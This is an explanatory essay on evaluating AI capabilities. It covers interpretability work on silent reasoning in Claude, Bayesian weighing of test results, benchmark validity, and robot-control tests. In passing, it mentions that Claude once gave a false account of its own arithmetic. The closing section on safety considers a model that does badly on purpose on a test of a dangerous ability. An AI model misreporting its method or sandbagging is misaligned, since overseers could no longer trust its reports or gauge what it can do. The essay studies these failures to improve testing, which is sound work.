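In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude carries out some reasoning in a small part of its internal activity. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes how researchers found it. They looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later in the text:

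scores = softmax(W · norm(J**h**))

Here **h** is again a token's list of numbers at one layer. J estimates how changing that list would affect the final layer, at that token and at later ones, on average across a thousand pieces of text. The "norm" step rescales the result, and W converts it into a score for every word or part of a word the model can produce. The highest-scoring words show what the model is ready to write about, even if it never does. The researchers call the space of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for J.

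One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and the pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In a test with 50 such two-step questions, replacing the middle step produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

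The pattern for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of the pattern for "8". To check this, the researchers compared replacing the middle step with replacing the answer itself. Replacing the middle step took effect in earlier layers, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

Claude can do more than one step of a calculation without writing the steps down. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49, and the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order through the layers. In another test, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while silently calculating 3² − 2. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared, although the text was only about the painting.

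The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these patterns at every token, over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether sentences were acceptable and found facts in a passage about as well as before.

School mathematics problems provide the most direct evidence of what writing does. Removing the patterns harmed Claude's answers much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers conclude that the written steps held results that Claude would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. This fits the explanation that writing provides storage, and it is evidence that Claude used these steps to reach its answers.

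Anthropic also observes that Claude's silent reasoning consists almost entirely of words, while human thoughts include images, sounds and planned movements. The researchers searched only for patterns tied to words, which makes this finding less surprising. They acknowledge that their method can miss concepts that take more than one token to write. Patterns for numbers were also harder to manipulate than patterns for countries, which could mean that some arithmetic happens elsewhere.

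A further experiment shows that the word patterns matter more than their size suggests. The researchers used a separate method to find the full pattern of activity for each middle step. The part in the J-space explained only about 10 to 15% of the variation in that pattern, but replacing it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while replacing the rest did so in 28%. The pattern for "spider" still corresponds to a word rather than a sentence, so Claude may use something like word meanings in its silent reasoning without using grammar, much as S.A. may have used single words as labels.

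Anthropic studied its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies models' internals, reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

Researchers have also trained transformers to get extra computation without writing as many words. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, which feeds the model's final internal state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. This gives the model another pass through its layers and preserves information that a single word would lose. Coconut did better than written reasoning on a test of logical planning but worse on school mathematics.

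### When can a reader rely on the written steps?

If the steps form an argument that someone can check, they are evidence for the answer no matter how the model found it. Lean would have accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture whatever had produced it. But a reader who only skims the steps and finds them sensible has gained little evidence for the answer, since the false working for the cosine also looked sensible.

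Written steps are weaker evidence of the model's method. They are most informative when the problem is too long to solve in a single pass, because the model then has to write out some of the work to get further. With an easy sum, the model may already have the answer before it writes the first step, so the steps may not show how it got that answer.

An experimenter can test whether a model used a particular step by changing that step and letting the model continue. When the model multiplies 47 by 38, for example, the experimenter could replace 376 with 386. If the model then writes 1,796, it used the altered number. If it still writes 1,786, it may have corrected the error, or it may never have needed the step.

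## How should capability be tested?

Altering a written step is informative because a model that uses the step should answer differently from one that ignores it. Similarly, a test result is evidence of an ability if a model with the ability is more likely to produce that result than a model without it.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much a result should change a tester's mind:

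posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the result if the ability is present / chance of the result if it is absent)

The odds are the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. The prior odds are based on what the tester believed before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are based on what the tester should believe afterwards. The tester also has to decide what counts as having the ability, for example solving at least 80% of new problems of a certain kind.

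### What an essay, a proof and a failure are worth

The probabilities in the second, third and fourth columns below are invented. The last two columns follow from them.

| Result | Probability of the ability before | Chance of the result with the ability | Chance without it | Ratio | Probability of the ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polished essay about a drug trial | 50% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 51% |
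| A machine-checked proof of an unsolved problem | 10% | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 1,000 | 99% |
| A wrong answer to a poor prompt | 50% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42% |
| A wrong answer to a good prompt, with time and tools | 50% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 5% |

The first row is about whether the model can judge medical evidence. Almost any current model could write the essay, whether or not it can judge medical evidence, so the ratio is close to 1. A reader who checks the essay's claims can put the result of that check into the formula instead.

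The second row concerns the ability to prove new theorems. The first chance is only 0.2 because even a model with that ability will fail at most unsolved problems. A proof is still strong evidence of the ability, because a model without it would hardly ever produce one. The chance that such a model would do so isn't zero, since the proof might have been in the training text, a person might have supplied the main idea, or the statement that the computer checked might differ from the theorem people had in mind. Ruling these out makes the evidence stronger.

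The last two rows show how much a failure depends on the test. If a poor prompt makes even capable models fail 70% of the time, one failure on it is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

Repeating a poor test doesn't help much either, because the failures aren't independent if the same prompt causes all of them. It would then be wrong to multiply the ratio of 0.71 by itself twenty times for twenty failures and conclude that the model had about a 0.1% chance of having the ability. In Jo's car-wash experiment, for example, a fuller prompt turned repeated failure into success.

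People seem to judge competence from the difficulty of the tasks and the person's past accuracy when they have that information. Mercier (2026) describes a growing body of research in which they do this, and found that participants could accurately predict another person's performance in arithmetic. The readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues knew neither the difficulty nor the past accuracy, and mostly had to go by the wording.

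The formula suggests two ways to improve a test. One is to make it harder for a model that lacks the ability to pass, by scoring correctness separately from style, using outputs that a program can check, and changing the superficial details of the problems. The other is to make a model that has the ability less likely to fail, by removing demands unrelated to that ability and giving the model suitable help.

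### Scoring the answer apart from the writing

Most benchmarks already avoid scoring style. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a correct answer. About 17% used a language model to judge at least some answers, and 13% used human ratings. The prose can influence both kinds of judge.

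A correct answer can come from the wrong method. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore scored answers and explanations separately in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a simpler version of the ARC grid puzzles that each depend on one basic concept, such as inside and outside. They asked three reasoning models to produce the final grid and state the rule that led to it.

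The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models received each grid as an array of numbers that stood for colours, and some of their rules depended on the numerical values, which the puzzle's designers had meant to be arbitrary.

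When the models received the puzzles as images, accuracy sometimes understated what they could do. In some cases, a model stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid because it had misjudged the grid's dimensions. Scoring only the grids would have hidden both the correct rule and the reason for the error.

However, the stated rules may not describe how the models found their answers. Mitchell notes that a model's rule almost always matched the grid it produced, and takes this as evidence that the model used the rule. But Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 also matched its answer. A wrong rule is a good reason to test a model further, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

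### Tests that use actions

Testers can avoid prose altogether by running the model's programs, passing its proofs to a checker such as Lean, or observing what happens when it acts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November 2026 test of the last kind. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

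Success depended on the physical result, so a well-written description of the task could not earn a point. In one task, the robot had to add a number to the one shown on an abacus, and it succeeded if the beads showed the correct sum. In another, it had to pour at least 150 ml of water through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect at the abacus, at playing a given melody on a toy piano, and at fitting a part onto a cart. But together, the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

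Each model ran 100 episodes, so the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is at most about 7 percentage points. Astra's 18-point lead on these ten tasks is therefore unlikely to be luck, but luck could easily explain the order of the other two models. The ten tasks are a small sample of what people do with their hands, so the 61% doesn't estimate how often Astra would succeed at housework in general.

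Tests on real robots also have to deal with worn parts and slipping objects. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the robotics company XDOF had models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts.

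Successes like these are strong evidence, but failures at physical tasks can be ambiguous. One of the humanoid tasks is to give checkmate in one move. A model that knocks over the queen may have found the right move but lost control of the hand. A tester could also ask the model for the move in text, to learn whether it failed at choosing the move or at carrying it out.

### Changing the surface of a problem

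In 1904, many experts believed that a German horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers with his hoof even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

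Mitchell uses this case to argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of animals and infants. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that there are still no adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She published six principles for doing better in AI Magazine in 2026. In short, researchers should:

- watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines;
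- run control experiments that test other explanations;
- vary the problems;
- investigate how a system reaches its answers;
- separate what it can do from what it happens to do;
- study its errors, and publish results that disappoint them.

Mitchell's example from infant research shows how long such testing can take. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only after being helped. When the researchers made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The original team replied with new experiments, and in 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the study and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says that AI researchers rarely test each other's claims so persistently.

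Mitchell and Martha Lewis varied a set of letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had outperformed people. In the original puzzles, if *abc* changes to *abd*, *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The new versions supplied an altered alphabet. If *t* and *k* swapped places, for instance, the letter after *s* would be *k*, so the answer would be *pqrk*. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse.

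Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, quotes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that models did much worse on problems when details like this were added.

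Those models are now old, so the results don't show how current ones would do. The method is still useful, because a model that has memorised a problem or learned a shortcut will often fail when the details change. But a variation can also make a problem harder. If people had also done much worse on the altered alphabets, the models' decline would have been weaker evidence of shortcuts.

### What makes a comparison fair?

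A human baseline helps only if people and machines face comparable tests. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) calls such comparisons "species-fair". It distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Babies, for example, probably know that things fall, because when they watch puppet shows they stare longer at an object that hangs in the air without support. They still drop their toys, as though they expected them to float, because they can't yet control their hands well.

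A fair test can also confirm a difference in capability. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the language's grammar. Because Nim didn't have to speak, his failure was much better evidence that he couldn't learn a language than a failure to learn spoken English would have been.

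Firestone draws three guidelines from research on image recognition:

- **Give machines human limits.** Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing but a network calls it a dog. When one team made the networks view images through a model of the human retina, the alterations that still fooled them also looked doglike to people.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label a pattern of black and white bars "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd. But those networks can choose only from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a few such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
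- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a certain size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, until researchers let them choose their own pieces. Their accuracy then collapsed too.

Some failures persisted even when the test was fair. Nine image networks could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching but did little better than chance at judging whether the shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone argues that neither human eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain this, so it probably reflected a real difference between the networks and people.

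*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. Kean and colleagues made a similar allowance for S.A. by giving him shape puzzles instead of syllogisms.

The comparison can also be unfair if the tester scores the machine against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Testing people on the same problems would help correct this, but Bean and colleagues found that only 32% of benchmark papers included a human baseline.

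### One model, several sets of controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) found that the same models looked weak or strong depending on how they controlled a robot. A model could set the force at each joint, write a program to do so, train a new controller, or give instructions to a pretrained one. Models that moved a robot arm directly completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

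Direct control of a walking robot requires about 83 commands a second, but the models could give only one every few seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while each model decided what to do. This let them test whether a model could choose the right movement without also testing its speed, but the scores don't show whether it could keep a real robot upright.

The number of attempts also mattered. On two simple tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a pinball in the air, most models did about equally well at first, but newer ones improved much more on later attempts. A test with one attempt would have missed most of the progress. The researchers invented the pinball game, so no model could have learned it from its training text.

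Help can also inflate a model's score. When language models supervised a trained arm controller, the combination usually did worse than the controller alone, though the best models came close and could help with tasks the controller couldn't do by itself. Someone who saw only the combined score might credit the language model with the controller's skill. Testers should therefore report what help a model had and how well that help works without the model.

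A smaller experiment shows that describing the options in words can limit a model's performance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had GPT-6 Astra operate a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on a simpler test when it chose from text descriptions of ready-made movements, but 90% of the time on a harder test when it used camera images and controlled the movements itself.

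These results show why a score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the prompt, the tools, the time for reasoning and the number of attempts. In July, Berman and colleagues wrote that leading models couldn't control humanoid robots without a trained controller. Four months later, Artificial Analysis reported Astra's 61 successes. The models had improved, but the tasks, practice and controls also differed, so the reports don't show how much of the change came from better models.

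Some tests should use ordinary prompts rather than the ones that work best. A company that wants to know how a chatbot will answer its customers should test it with questions customers actually type, even badly worded ones. It should count wrong answers as failures, even if an expert could get the right answer from the same model with a better prompt.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

A benchmark called a test of reasoning may mostly test reading, memory or arithmetic. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure.

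Bean and colleagues had 29 experts look for this in benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that:

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

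These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, including some of the best-known ones.

Some flaws in benchmarks come from reusing existing material because it is convenient. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from those questions doesn't test how well a model handles awkward numbers, but people may still read the score as a measure of general mathematical ability.

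Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because their training text included the originals. The problems also mix reading, logic and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was lacking. A high score is also poor evidence of general logical reasoning, though some people have cited it as such.

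*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a statistical check. Different tests of mathematics should correlate with each other, and less strongly with tests of other abilities. The second condition is harder to meet for language models, because their scores on most tests rise together. If two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and also with a reading test, these correlations are not evidence that the tests measure mathematics in particular.

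### Do text tests already predict practical ability?

Someone might object that this care is unnecessary, because models that do well on text tests have turned out to be good at practical tasks too. The best evidence for this objection comes from robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots, and language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every system designed only for robots. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how OpenAI's 3D modelling demonstrations led people to wonder whether GPT-6 Astra could control a robot. It controlled one well enough to paint a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries.

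The objection is partly right, because scores on demanding tests correlate with one another, and a model near the top in mathematics and programming is a reasonable choice for an unfamiliar task. Mitchell writes in her essay that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world, which is too strong if it means they predict nothing.

Most of the successful tests have answers that someone can check, so their success doesn't justify judging a model by its prose. They also predict a model's rank better than its level of ability. Epoch AI's index rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 about equally, but Fable did better on Epoch AI's own work and Astra did better with the humanoid robot. Neither model got a sock into the washing machine, which nobody could have predicted from the index.

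Text tests also provide little evidence about abilities they leave out. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that current benchmarks concentrate on abilities that models have already mastered and mostly neglect others, such as learning over a long period and judging one's own knowledge. Predictions based on these benchmarks are least reliable for jobs that depend on the neglected abilities.

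### Which mistakes matter for safety?

Overrating a fluent model leads people to trust it with work it can't do. Suppose a hospital would lose nine times as much from a bad judgment about a drug trial as it would gain from a good one. It should rely on the model only if the chance of a good judgment is above 90%. Even if a model with the ability always judged well, a hospital that had seen only the polished essay in the table could put that chance at about 51%. Developers face the same problem when they ask one model to check another's safety, because a fluent but careless review could persuade them to release a dangerous system.

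Underrating a model because of a poor test is more serious when the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers may leave out safeguards because the model failed their test, and someone with a better prompt or better tools may then get it to do the task. A model that did badly on purpose would lead developers to the same mistake, and a better prompt might not reveal what it can do.

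The probability that justifies action therefore differs greatly between the two cases. If missing a danger would do a hundred times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of the dangerous ability is above 1%. With the invented numbers in the table, a failure on a poor test leaves that chance at 42%, and even a failure on a good test leaves it at 5%. A second failure, on an independent and equally good test, would lower the 5% to about 0.3%. Repeating the first test with the same prompt would not have that effect, because whatever hid the ability the first time could hide it again.
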